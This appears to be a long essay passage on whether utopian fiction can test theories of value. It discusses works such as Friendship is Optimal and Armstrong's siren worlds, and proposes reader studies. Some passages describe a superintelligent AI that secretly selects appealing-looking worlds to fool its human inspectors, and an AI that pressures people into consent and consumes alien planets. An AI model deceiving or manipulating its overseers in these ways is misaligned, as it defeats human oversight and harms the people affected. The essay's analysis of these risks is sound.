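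The adaptation starts with a farmer weeding his field. A polite woman from Transition Services tells him that the world ended about ten minutes ago. Anyone can now have anything they want, so his crop is worthless. She cures his bad knee, but he looks at his fields and feels that his life's work has come to nothing. A man with a brain injury agrees to let her colleagues heal him, and weeps when he can think clearly again. A mother demands that they bring back her dead son. They reply that they must first consult his father and friends, because a resurrection affects other people too, and that it will take three hours.

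These scenes are moving because the old world is still fresh in everyone's mind, as the pawnshops were for the Cratchits. The new rulers also ask permission at every step. People can later move to various "heavens", including some where they have to work, and enter "deep dives", simulations in which they forget that they live in a utopia.

The adapter called it a favourite depiction of utopia, partly because it explores the drawbacks of such a world so well. One reader agreed, praising its many ways of life and its reliance on consent, but noted that nobody was left to help, a serious loss for people who like helping. The world does provide imitation people without consciousness, who could presumably pretend to need help. Another reader was surprised by the adapter's choice and wasn't sure this world was a utopia. Someone else was disturbed to find the deep dives so attractive, since they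 seem to imply that utopia is bearable only if people can forget about it.

The harshest critic called the utopia a horror in which an all-powerful authority makes everyone's choices irrelevant, and wrote that "a stake you can revoke was never staked". Someone suggested asking the authority to check whether you would ever revoke it. Another reader was happy to live without stakes because they found it exhausting how much of life is a gamble. A single heaven probably can't satisfy both readers, but a world with several heavens might, if the critic's heaven had no way out. The authority would then have to let people bind their future selves, but its whole system depends on asking them again.

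In "The Gentle Romance" (2025), former OpenAI researcher Richard Ngo avoids the sudden arrival. He follows one man from his first pair of smart glasses, whose AI assistant he leaves switched off for months, to a distant future in which he has become part of a mind made up of many people. No single step is shocking, and the story illustrates Karnofsky's point about living through a great change one step at a time.

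Because the story moves gently, Ngo can also leave out how society changed around the man. One reader asked how the man keeps his job as a programmer after AIs surpass him, since he spends his time talking to users and the AIs understand people very well. The reader also asked where the AIs had gone by the end, and what laws or technical safeguards had kept them from taking over. These complaints are about how humanity reached the ending, which the same reader was willing to call a utopia. Readers who regard joining a collective mind as a kind of death will have a more basic objection, however slowly it happens.

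### A pony for everyone

Readers disagree most sharply over "Friendship is Optimal" (2012), a novella by the pseudonymous writer Iceman. In the story, a games company creates an artificial intelligence to run an online game based on the children's cartoon *My Little Pony*. The AI appears as the cartoon's ruler, Princess Celestia, and its goal is to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies". It becomes superintelligent and offers to copy people's minds into the game, a process that destroys their brains. Those who accept live there as long as they like, in worlds designed to suit them, with conscious pony friends created for each person.

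Iceman describes the machine's goal and methods openly, so the story has no hidden catch. Celestia does care about what each person values. One character gets intellectual puzzles that are always just hard enough, and another, who dislikes the whole idea of ponies, gets beer and sex. She doesn't edit anyone's mind without permission. A reader who thinks a good life consists of friendship, achievement and enjoyment may find very little missing, and may think escaping death is well worth having hooves.

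Other readers see it as a horror story. Celestia must get consent before copying anyone, but she is far more persuasive than any human and keeps trying until nearly everyone gives in. As the population shrinks, life on Earth becomes so lonely and difficult that the remaining people have little choice. Friends and relatives may end up in separate worlds with companions made to fit them, much as Stephen and Helen did. She also turns the rest of the universe into computing material, including the planets of aliens who don't meet her definition of human.

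Much of this disagreement comes from readers judging different parts of the story. Someone can think that the ponies have excellent lives and that Celestia had no right to destroy the aliens. If she had left the aliens alone and accepted a refusal, readers would still disagree about life inside the game, mainly about whether it matters that she made your best friend for you. Iceman never shows that milder version, so we can't tell from a reader's verdict on the whole story which part decided it. Karnofsky, whose list of utopian fiction was one place people looked for such stories, expected another item on it to sound like "a utopia to some readers and a dystopia to others".

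### Contests, grants and rankings

In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, held a worldbuilding contest with up to $100,000 in prizes. Entries had to describe a 2045 that was not a dystopia, in which artificial intelligence as capable as people had existed for at least five years and there had been no major war or other global catastrophe. Entrants supplied a timeline of how their world came about, two short stories about a day in someone's life, answers to a set of questions, and a piece of art, video or music. The public could comment on the finalists before the judges chose the winners. First place went to "Bridging Demonstration".

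The rules dealt with several common weaknesses of utopias. Entrants had to write a timeline explaining how their world came about, and two stories, which let them show at least two ways of life. But one finalist worried that the fiction had undermined the explanation. The entry relied on a detailed plan for making AI safe, which didn't fit into the stories, and readers were likely to treat it as a symbol. The prizes also rewarded plausibility and imagination, so the result doesn't show how many people would have liked to live in the winning world.

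A 2025 project aims to produce books in which AI brings about utopia. Some critics argue that AI systems learn from the stories they are trained on, so too much writing about dangerous AI could help to produce it. Alexander and his colleagues doubted this, and he joked that if it were true, a few thousand books about well-behaved AI would solve the problem. The founders of a business that publishes AI-written fiction then offered to produce the books, and he gave them a grant. Since the books are meant mainly as training data, they could succeed even if no human found the utopia attractive.

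In response to the grant, someone published an interview with plex, who works on AI safety, about what a good future should be like. The interviewer pressed plex on questions a story could easily skip, such as who gets to keep the original Earth. Plex called this the Jerusalem problem and suggested giving the Earth to whoever would give up most of the rest of the universe for it. They also discussed how to have real stakes without real death. In one proposed world, villagers who fail to store enough food for the winter lose some of their people to a land of the ancestors. The dead live on there, and the villagers can win them back through hard work. The interviewer thought this sounded fun but still a bit like a role-playing game. Plex agreed that something is lost when challenges are artificial, but thought the loss tiny compared with what people lose to real ones.

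In 2026 a member of LessWrong proposed ranking descriptions of good futures by how good, specific and plausible they are. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, compared them in pairs and scored them the way chess players are rated, and people could vote too. A commenter objected to letting an AI do the scoring, and the ranking's creator was open to turning that off. The early leader was *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, about what powerful AI could do for medicine, poverty and government. The ranking's creator didn't consider it a great vision of utopia. A commenter wanted to disqualify it because it described a world whose problems had all been solved without explaining who solved them. Another replied that it is useful to know where you would like to go even before you know how to get there.

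### How many readers were persuaded

None of these worlds has been shown to appeal to a wide range of people, though the Culture comes closest. Its admirers include Elon Musk, who in a conversation transcribed in *The future of AI* called Banks's books probably the best picture of a future with superintelligent machines. Banks described the Culture to Roberts as "hippy commies with hyper-weapons" and said he pretty much despised American libertarianism, though critics had claimed the Culture as a libertarian ideal. Because the Culture appeals to people with such different politics, it avoids one common reason for disliking a utopia. But these people may admire different parts of it, and some readers call it a dystopia.

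The admirers are also a small and devoted group. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* noted that Wikipedia's main article on the Culture ran to about nine thousand words, slightly longer than its article on Jane Austen, who has far more readers. Most of the evidence about the other stories comes from comments on LessWrong and related websites, where people tend to be unusually keen on living for ever and uploading their minds. Someone who has read a million and a half words of *Worth the Candle* is also likely to be inclined to like the epilogue. Karnofsky recommended the epilogue after hearing that it resembled his own scheme of four doors, but he hadn't read it because the book was so long.

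Points and comments mostly measure whether people enjoyed a story, and they can enjoy one without wanting to live in it. Karnofsky's survey used short descriptions, and no one seems to have given these stories to a broad sample of readers and asked whether they would move there or be glad for their children to be born there. Until someone does, the best evidence that a successful utopia can be written is that a few readers say they have found one, though they don't all name the same story.

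## Whether a convincing story is a fair test

Even if thousands of readers in many countries agreed that they would like to live in the world one of these stories described, the author's ideas about what is good could still be wrong. And Wells may have failed to win Orwell over because of his writing rather than his ideas. How much a story can show about a theory of value depends on the exact terms of the test.

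### The terms of the test

The test needs a theory of value and a skilled author who understands it and preferably believes it. The theory lists what makes a world good, and the author invents a society with plenty of everything on the list. She can decide anything the theory leaves open, such as the climate or the marriage customs, but she can't rely on a good that the theory doesn't recognise. Readers who don't already hold the theory then read her story. The theory passes if most of them would, on reflection, want to live in that world, whether or not they enjoyed the story, and fails otherwise.

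Authors will find it hard to write a story that contains only the good they want to test. A hedonist who writes about a world of pleasure will probably give her characters friends and jokes, because characters without them are difficult to write. If readers like the result, they may like it for the friendships, so she has shown only that pleasure and friendship are attractive together.

A failure challenges the theory more directly. Uckelman (2024), in *Fiction Writing as Philosophical Methodology*, reports a logical form that the philosopher Sören Häggqvist proposed for thought experiments. Applied to a utopia, it goes like this:

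1. A certain society is possible.
2. If the theory is true, life in that society would be very good.
3. Life in that society would not be very good.
4. So the theory is false.

The reasoning is valid, so a defender of the theory has to reject one of the first three statements. She can challenge the second by saying that the author depicted the wrong society. Readers' reactions are the only evidence for the third statement, so she can also challenge that one by saying that readers misjudged the society.

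*Brave New World* leaves much room for both replies. Plumer (2020), in *Is There Such a Thing as Literary Cognition?*, describes the philosopher Mitchell Green's reading of the novel as an argument against hedonistic utilitarianism, roughly the view that society should produce as much pleasure as possible. On Green's reading, people in a society organised on that principle would lack freedom of thought and the ability to reflect critically on their surroundings, so life would be intolerable to everyone except those who had lost the capacity for such things. The society is therefore unacceptable, and the theory is wrong about how to achieve happiness.

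A hedonist can answer that her theory doesn't require stunted embryos, and that Huxley chose to include them. She can also point out that Green's argument makes an exception for people who have lost the capacity for critical thought. That describes nearly everyone in the World State, so nearly everyone there finds life quite tolerable. If the theory is wrong, it is wrong because happiness isn't enough, and the argument relies on readers to feel this without establishing it.

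### What an author learns by trying

The best argument for the test is that trying to write a story set in a utopia can expose a problem with it before anyone reads the story. Yudkowsky couldn't think of a story set in his world of granted wishes, and in *Serious Stories* he says that this felt slightly wrong to him. He ignored the feeling because he assumed that a flawless world would naturally be the end of all stories, which excused authors from having to imagine one.

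Uckelman helps explain why the feeling was worth attention. She argues that the author of a good story should be able to say why the characters do everything they do. The reasons come from what the characters want and believe, and the plot grows out of conflicts between their aims. If an author can't find a plot, it may be because nobody in her world has a reason to do anything. In Yudkowsky's world, a woman who wants a garden gets one by wishing for it. She never has to choose the plants, wait for spring or argue with her neighbour about the hedge. If those activities were part of what made a garden worth having, the lack of a story reveals a real loss.

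But an author may fail to find a plot for other reasons. She may have only learned to write about murders. Two old friends can have plenty of reasons to spend an afternoon together, and the afternoon can still make a thin story. So it is more useful for the author to ask whether her characters would have reasons to get up in the morning, which she can answer without finding a plot that would sell.

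Writing also forces an author to apply general principles to particular people. Uckelman's example is Rawls's veil of ignorance, the idea that people should choose the rules of their society without knowing what position they will have in it. A philosopher can discuss this in the abstract, but someone who writes about a society run on those rules has to decide what happens to a particular family. Fiction is a better test of what is good than of what would work, because authors can assume things without defending them. A utopian writer can stipulate endless clean energy and honest officials, so readers don't reject her world just because it would be expensive.

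### Whether readers learn anything from novels

Philosophers have long argued about whether fiction gives people knowledge. Martha Nussbaum, a leading defender of the idea that it does, thinks that without novels our experience is "too confined and too parochial", and that a book like Dickens's *Hard Times* makes comfortable readers recognise factory workers as people with loves and ambitions. If she is right, a novel could show readers what life in a utopia would be like for the people in it, which a list of institutions can't do.

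Plumer objects that a good biography could do the same as *Hard Times*, and that Dickens had worked in a factory himself. Utopian authors haven't lived in the societies they describe, and neither has anyone a biographer could write about. So nobody can check their work. A historian can compare *Hard Times* with the letters of real workers, but no such records exist for Wells's future. Harold, in *Literary Cognitivism*, describes a related danger in William Styron's novel about the slave rebel Nat Turner. Critics feared it would leave white readers wrongly believing they knew what it was like to be enslaved. *The Adventure* could likewise leave a reader wrongly confident that she knows what it is like to live for centuries.

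Peter Lamarque and Stein Haugom Olsen are among the best-known philosophers on the other side. *Learning from Fiction* (Currie, Ferguson and colleagues, 2024) explains that they don't deny that people can learn from novels, but argue that valuing a novel as art is different from valuing it for its truth. Harold illustrates this with *Lolita*, where a reader can follow the theme of self-delusion without asking whether human relationships really require it. *The Cognitive Value of Literary Fiction* (Cools and Verheyen, 2019) describes such sceptics as regarding anything readers learn as an accidental side effect. By this standard, someone who uses *News from Nowhere* to test Morris's ideas is no longer reading it as literature. That doesn't make the test unfair, but it means a utopia's literary reputation doesn't show whether its theory passes.

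Jerome Stolnitz raised a more serious objection to the test. He argued that the truths people find in fiction are either too vague to be worth much or unsupported by the book. A reader of *Brave New World* might learn that pleasure isn't everything, which she probably knew already. Or she might conclude that a contented society has to condition its children, but Huxley offers no evidence for that.

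Two replies to Stolnitz apply rather well to utopias. Peter Kivy thinks that readers treat a novel's ideas as hypotheses and test them against their own experience, including between sittings. Someone halfway through *Walden Two* can notice whether she would mind never being thanked for cooking dinner. Noël Carroll thinks that stories draw out and organise evidence already in the reader's mind. Most of the evidence on a question about value may be there, since Moore could judge his world of pure pleasure just by imagining it.

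Yudkowsky himself warned against treating stories as evidence. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he complains that people who hear about advanced AI bring up *The Terminator* as if it had happened on another planet. A storyteller, unlike a forecaster, can't describe events as probabilities. He illustrates this with a hero who creeps through an alien spaceship carrying a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability and an iron crowbar with 20 per cent. Yudkowsky once made the mistake too. When someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence that linking brains to computers wouldn't make people much cleverer, he replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was arguing about a fictional character's injuries.

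The warning rules out many popular arguments about utopia. Huxley's novel can't prove that contented people stop reading Shakespeare, because he chose that outcome. But the warning doesn't rule out the test, because readers' reactions to a story are real, and so is an author's failure to think of one. Both are evidence about what people want, though not about how a society would turn out.

Even a convincing story may be poor evidence about values. Currie and colleagues suggest that fiction is an unreliable setting for learning about values, because readers can't easily separate their response to the question from their response to everything else in the book. For example, an author can make an outlook attractive by giving it to a charming character. Philosophers keep their thought experiments short and plain partly to avoid this, but some critics distrust even those, because they think people's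 judgment is unreliable in very unusual cases. Both objections apply to a novel about life in the year 3000, which is long and describes a very unusual case. However, people also rely on charm and emotion when they argue about values in ordinary conversation, and a reader can at least put the book down and think.

Experiments suggest that readers are careless about facts in fiction. In a 1999 study that Currie and colleagues describe, people were more likely to accept a false claim in a story, such as that mental illness is contagious, if they thought the story was fiction than if they thought it was true. But readers tend to resist an author's moral judgments. So a reader of a utopia may believe too easily that the society would work while refusing to believe that it would be good.

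### Good worlds that fail

A story about a good world can be unconvincing for reasons that wouldn't make that world a worse place to live. Its happiness may have nothing to contrast with, it may seem to have only one way of life, its customs may be strange, or readers may not take the author's word for anything.

The test also requires the author to represent the theory faithfully and tell a good story, and these aims conflict. Plumer points out that the qualities of a good thought experiment, such as precision and directness, tend to spoil a story, which needs subtlety. If the author sticks closely to the theory, her book will probably read like a lecture, and readers may dislike the world because they disliked the lecture. A richer book will include things that aren't in the theory, so nobody will know whether readers were responding to the theory or to the additions.

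Readers may also carry expectations from stories into their judgments of a life. Harold notes that people can be misled by expecting their own lives to have a clear central conflict, as novels do. Yudkowsky says that stories in which everything goes right grate horribly, but he isn't sure that such a life would grate on the person living it. If it wouldn't, a reader who winces at a utopia is judging it as a story rather than as a place to live.

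Today's readers also live in a world with a lot of suffering. In *Serious Stories*, Yudkowsky wonders whether a child who grew up without cancer or slavery would eventually find *Romeo and Juliet* a relic. Such a child might enjoy stories about her own world that would bore us. Our own world might also have failed the test with readers from the past, since Karnofsky and Yudkowsky both think it would appal many of them.

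### Bad worlds that pass

A bad world can also read well. Stuart Armstrong, who wrote *The Adventure*, gives an extreme example in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014). He imagines an artificial intelligence that is far cleverer than people and secretly evil. It can only propose future worlds for people to inspect, each with a plan for bringing it about. If the inspectors approve a world, the plan goes ahead. The machine can't lie about the plan, but it chooses which worlds to show, so it will look for a *siren world*, which seems irresistible but hides something hideous.

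Armstrong describes how he thinks such a world would win him over. At first it would look complicated, wrong and rather frightening, with a hint of something more. As he studied it, it would seem to confirm ideas about a worthwhile life that he had never been able to put into words. Every doubt would lead to a new insight, and he would feel that he was learning what goodness is, while the suffering would be somewhere too complicated for him to find.

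Armstrong's example is uncomfortably close to how Yudkowsky was won over by his world of secret science. It shows that a growing sense that a world is right doesn't prove that the world is good, though it doesn't show that Yudkowsky was fooled.

The inspectors can't protect themselves just by looking more carefully. Armstrong counts everything they might do as part of their *inspection criteria*, including their values, summary statistics and cunning plans for finding out what is really going on. These criteria are far simpler than an entire future, so that future could contain plenty that the inspectors would miss.

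The danger exists even without an evil machine. If siren worlds are possible, anyone who searches every possible world for the most appealing one will eventually come across them. Armstrong allows that real eutopias may outnumber them, since a siren world needs extra machinery to hide its horrors, so he worries more about *marketing worlds*, which seem as good as possible. These needn't conceal any torture, but nothing ensures that they are pleasant to live in.

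He asks readers to compare two rulers. One has a population of happy people and leaves them alone. The other has puppets that can do anything or appear to feel anything, and no outside observer can tell them from real people. If an inspector scores both populations for happiness, the puppets will score higher, because people who are really happy still sulk, get bored and forget to smile, and they don't keep telling observers how happy they are.

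Searching through more worlds makes this worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are a trillion possible worlds. A million of them are good and score about 85 out of 100 for appeal. One is a dreadful marketing world that scores 99, and the rest score badly. Someone who looks at ten million worlds at random can expect to find about ten good ones and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding the marketing world. If they instead look at all trillion and pick the highest score, they will choose the marketing world.

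Armstrong's main remedy is for the inspectors to pick at random among all the worlds they would call really great, instead of looking for the best one. The marketing world would then lose its advantage, because in the invented example it would be one of a million and one acceptable worlds. A reader suggested taking the first acceptable world that turns up, which Armstrong preferred to searching a fixed number of random worlds.

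A third option is to keep the search small but sensible. Armstrong imagines people facing 25 important yes-or-no decisions, which together lead to about 33 million possible futures. A set this small is unlikely to include a marketing world, but because the decisions matter, it is much more likely to include a good one than 33 million futures picked at random. This works only if none of the decisions is about switching on a machine that itself tries to please the inspectors.

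One of Armstrong's readers doubted that marketing worlds were plausible, because the things people value tend to go together. A car designed to be fast, efficient and durable won't be shaped like a brick, even if nobody specifies its shape. Likewise, a society with excellent education and real freedom will probably have little crime. Armstrong replied that a world can have plenty of two good things without being the world that has the most of either. And a search for whatever looks best will give up real liberty whenever this makes the appearance of liberty more convincing.

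The reader's point holds for moderate improvements and Armstrong's for extremes, which is a good reason to accept moderate improvements, as Armstrong recommends. But another reader described a case where his remedy might fail. Machines that are nearly right could be much more common than machines that are exactly right, and each might produce a world that looks fine and isn't. Bad worlds would then be common among those that look acceptable, so choosing one at random wouldn't help. Armstrong found this interesting but gave no answer. Years later, someone asked whether people could search for the best world if they carefully accounted for everything they were unsure about. Armstrong largely agreed that they could, though he thought some pressure against searching too hard might still be useful.

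### How far a novelist can fool her readers

A human author is a much weaker searcher than Armstrong's machine. She may consider a few dozen worlds before choosing one, and she has no detailed model of each reader's mind. Her world also can't contain horrors that nobody has thought of, because nothing happens in it beyond what people imagine. Any hidden horrors in the society of *News from Nowhere* would appear only if somebody built it and had to fill in everything that Morris left out.

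Authors do select for appeal, though. They describe the festival, leave out the sewage works, and revise whatever their first readers disliked. Publishers and readers then select again. If people have written several thousand utopias, the few that readers still love were chosen from a fairly large pool because they please. That is a reason to be a little suspicious of them, but several thousand books is a tiny number compared with a trillion worlds. A program that wrote a million utopias and kept the one readers rated highest would be closer to what Armstrong fears.

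His remedy suggests judging stories against a pass mark rather than against each other. A competition rewards the author who is best at pleasing readers, and beyond a certain point that may depend more on technique than on the imagined world. If a story passes whenever most readers would be glad to live in its world, the author gains nothing by impressing them further.

### What a shortage of convincing utopias proves

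How much these errors matter depends on how often they happen. The following example illustrates this with invented numbers and Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence. Suppose someone starts with even odds on whether value is fragile in Yudkowsky's sense. She thinks that if value is fragile, there is a 0.95 chance that nobody will have written a convincing utopia. If she finds none, how much she should change her belief depends on how likely that result would be if value were not fragile.

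| Chance of no convincing utopia if value is not fragile | Belief in fragility if there is none | Belief in fragility if there is one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.06 |

The first row is for someone who thinks that good worlds usually read badly. She would expect to find no convincing utopia whether or not value is fragile, so her belief that it is fragile rises only from 0.50 to 0.54 (0.95 divided by the sum of 0.95 and 0.80). The last row is for someone who thinks that a competent author could easily make a good world attractive. For her, the lack of a convincing utopia is surprising unless value is fragile, so her belief rises to 0.83. These two people could judge every utopia the same way and still draw very different conclusions about whether value is fragile.

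A single convincing utopia would change both their beliefs more than the lack of one does. Even in the first row, belief in fragility would fall from 0.50 to 0.20. But this assumes that bad worlds seldom pass the test. If authors are good at making bad worlds attractive, the chance of finding a convincing utopia when value is fragile might be 0.20 instead of 0.05. In the first row, that would equal the chance when value is not fragile, so neither finding one nor failing to find one would be evidence about whether value is fragile.

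Counting failed books doesn't help much either. If the figures of 0.95 and 0.80 applied to each book separately, treating ten failures as independent evidence would lead to a belief of about 0.85. But if all ten authors failed for the same reason, such as the difficulty of writing about happiness, the tenth failure adds almost no evidence beyond the first.

The figure of 0.95 may also be too high, because a human author has human values, including those she couldn't list, and may put them into her world without noticing. Human values could therefore be fragile, and very hard to specify to a machine, yet still easy for her to depict. If so, the lack of convincing utopias is even weaker evidence that they are fragile.

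### Direction without a destination

Orwell didn't think the failure of utopias was a reason to give up on a better society. He suggested that the real aim of socialism was human brotherhood rather than happiness, which might always be a by-product. People endure torture in Gestapo prisons, he wrote, because they want a world where human beings "love one another instead of swindling and murdering one another", not for the sake of a centrally heated, strip-lit paradise. They want that world as a first step, and he thought that trying to predict the later steps in detail only confused matters.

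Orwell was writing at Christmas 1943, when soldiers were bleeding to death in the Russian snow and homeless children were searching the ruins of German cities for food. He thought making such suffering impossible was a good objective, even though the world had never experienced the peace it wanted and so couldn't say exactly what it would be like. He concluded that socialists should know the general direction but not prophesy in detail, because "whoever tries to imagine perfection simply reveals his own emptiness".

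Marx and Engels refused to describe the socialist future long before Orwell wrote. In *On Marxian Utopophobia*, Leopold finds three arguments in their writings: that blueprints are undemocratic, impossible and unnecessary. The second is the closest to Orwell's. In 1881, Dutch socialists wanted a congress to discuss which laws to pass first after taking power, and Marx told them that the question had no answer yet because everything would depend on the circumstances. He said that nobody in eighteenth-century France could have foreseen how the middle class would put its demands into effect.

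Leopold argues that plans can be useful even though none will be accurate. People plan where they want to be in fifteen years, and those plans help shape their lives even though a death or a job offer may disrupt them. He compares a utopia to a guidebook, which a tourist can consult without visiting everything in it. A picture of a future society can also help people persevere. The hero of *News from Nowhere*, tired of political meetings, says of the socialist future, "If I could but see a day of it".

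Orwell's own reaction to Wells is a further difficulty for his argument. He shared Wells's aims, and so wanted to move in the same direction, but he recoiled from the result. If each step can be an improvement and the last one still leads to a dull garden suburb, knowing the direction isn't enough. Orwell could answer that people don't have to take all the steps at once, and that they can end the war, see how things are, and then decide what they want next.

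Karnofsky gives roughly this answer. His survey respondents readily agreed on first steps such as ending hunger. He admits he can't imagine a utopia very well, but he feels sure people can build one gradually. In his view, the creepiness of fictional utopias reflects the limits of imagination more than the limits of what is possible. He still worries that people who can't imagine a wonderful future may not care enough about losing it.

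Both replies are good advice for people who want to improve the world now, but they don't exempt a theory of value from the test. Orwell and Karnofsky don't claim to know what makes every possible world good. A theory meant to explain that must also cover life after hunger and war are gone, which is where rival theories differ most. A hedonist and a believer in objective goods will agree that we should cure malaria, but disagree about whether everyone should then enter an experience machine.

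### Fairer tests

Researchers could reduce some of these errors by recruiting readers of different ages, countries and politics, and by reporting how many would move to the fictional world and how many would refuse, not just the average rating. They should also ask again after a month. Currie and colleagues point out that many experiments question people immediately after reading, when a story may have changed only their mood. The delay would also give readers time to do the kind of testing that Kivy describes.

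As Yudkowsky's first law of fun recommends, the story should show an ordinary day rather than an arrival, because newcomers feel a contrast that residents no longer do. A day several years later is a harder test, but closer to what living there would be like. Readers should also follow several people, including someone who is unlucky in love and someone who thinks the society is a mistake, because one day in one life isn't enough.

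Several authors should write stories for each theory, so that one clumsy writer can't discredit it. Before anyone else reads the stories, the theory's supporters should confirm that it counts the worlds described as very good. That would prevent the complaint that hedonists can make about Huxley. Opponents should also check the stories and point out any attractive features that the theory doesn't account for.

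Researchers also need to know how often good lives fail the test. They could write accurate accounts of people who are thoroughly content, present them as science fiction and see how many readers would refuse to live that way. If most would refuse, rejecting a utopia is weak evidence against it, and the first row of the table is closest to the truth. If readers generally like these accounts, the last row becomes more plausible.

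The most informative design would use pairs of stories that differ in a single value. One author writes a day in a good world, then rewrites it with the same characters, events and jokes, except that nobody has any privacy. Half the readers see each version. Dull prose or strange customs would put readers off both versions about equally, so a difference between the two groups in how much they want to live there is probably due to privacy.

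Such pairs could also help measure fragility. Health economists ask people how many years in good health would be worth as much to them as ten years with a certain illness. Researchers could show a third group both versions and ask how many years in the complete world would be worth as much as ten in the world without privacy. A reader who says nine thinks that losing privacy removes a tenth of a life's value. If she says one, she thinks it removes nine-tenths, which is much closer to what Yudkowsky means by fragile. Some readers would report a large loss just to show how much they care about privacy, so the researchers should ask the same question about something trivial, such as the colour of the buses.

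Some values can't be shown in a story's scenes. Every scene will be the same whether a character's friends are conscious or only perfect imitations, so the author has to state which they are. Readers will then be judging that one statement, much as they judge Nozick's experience machine, and the rest of the story won't help them.
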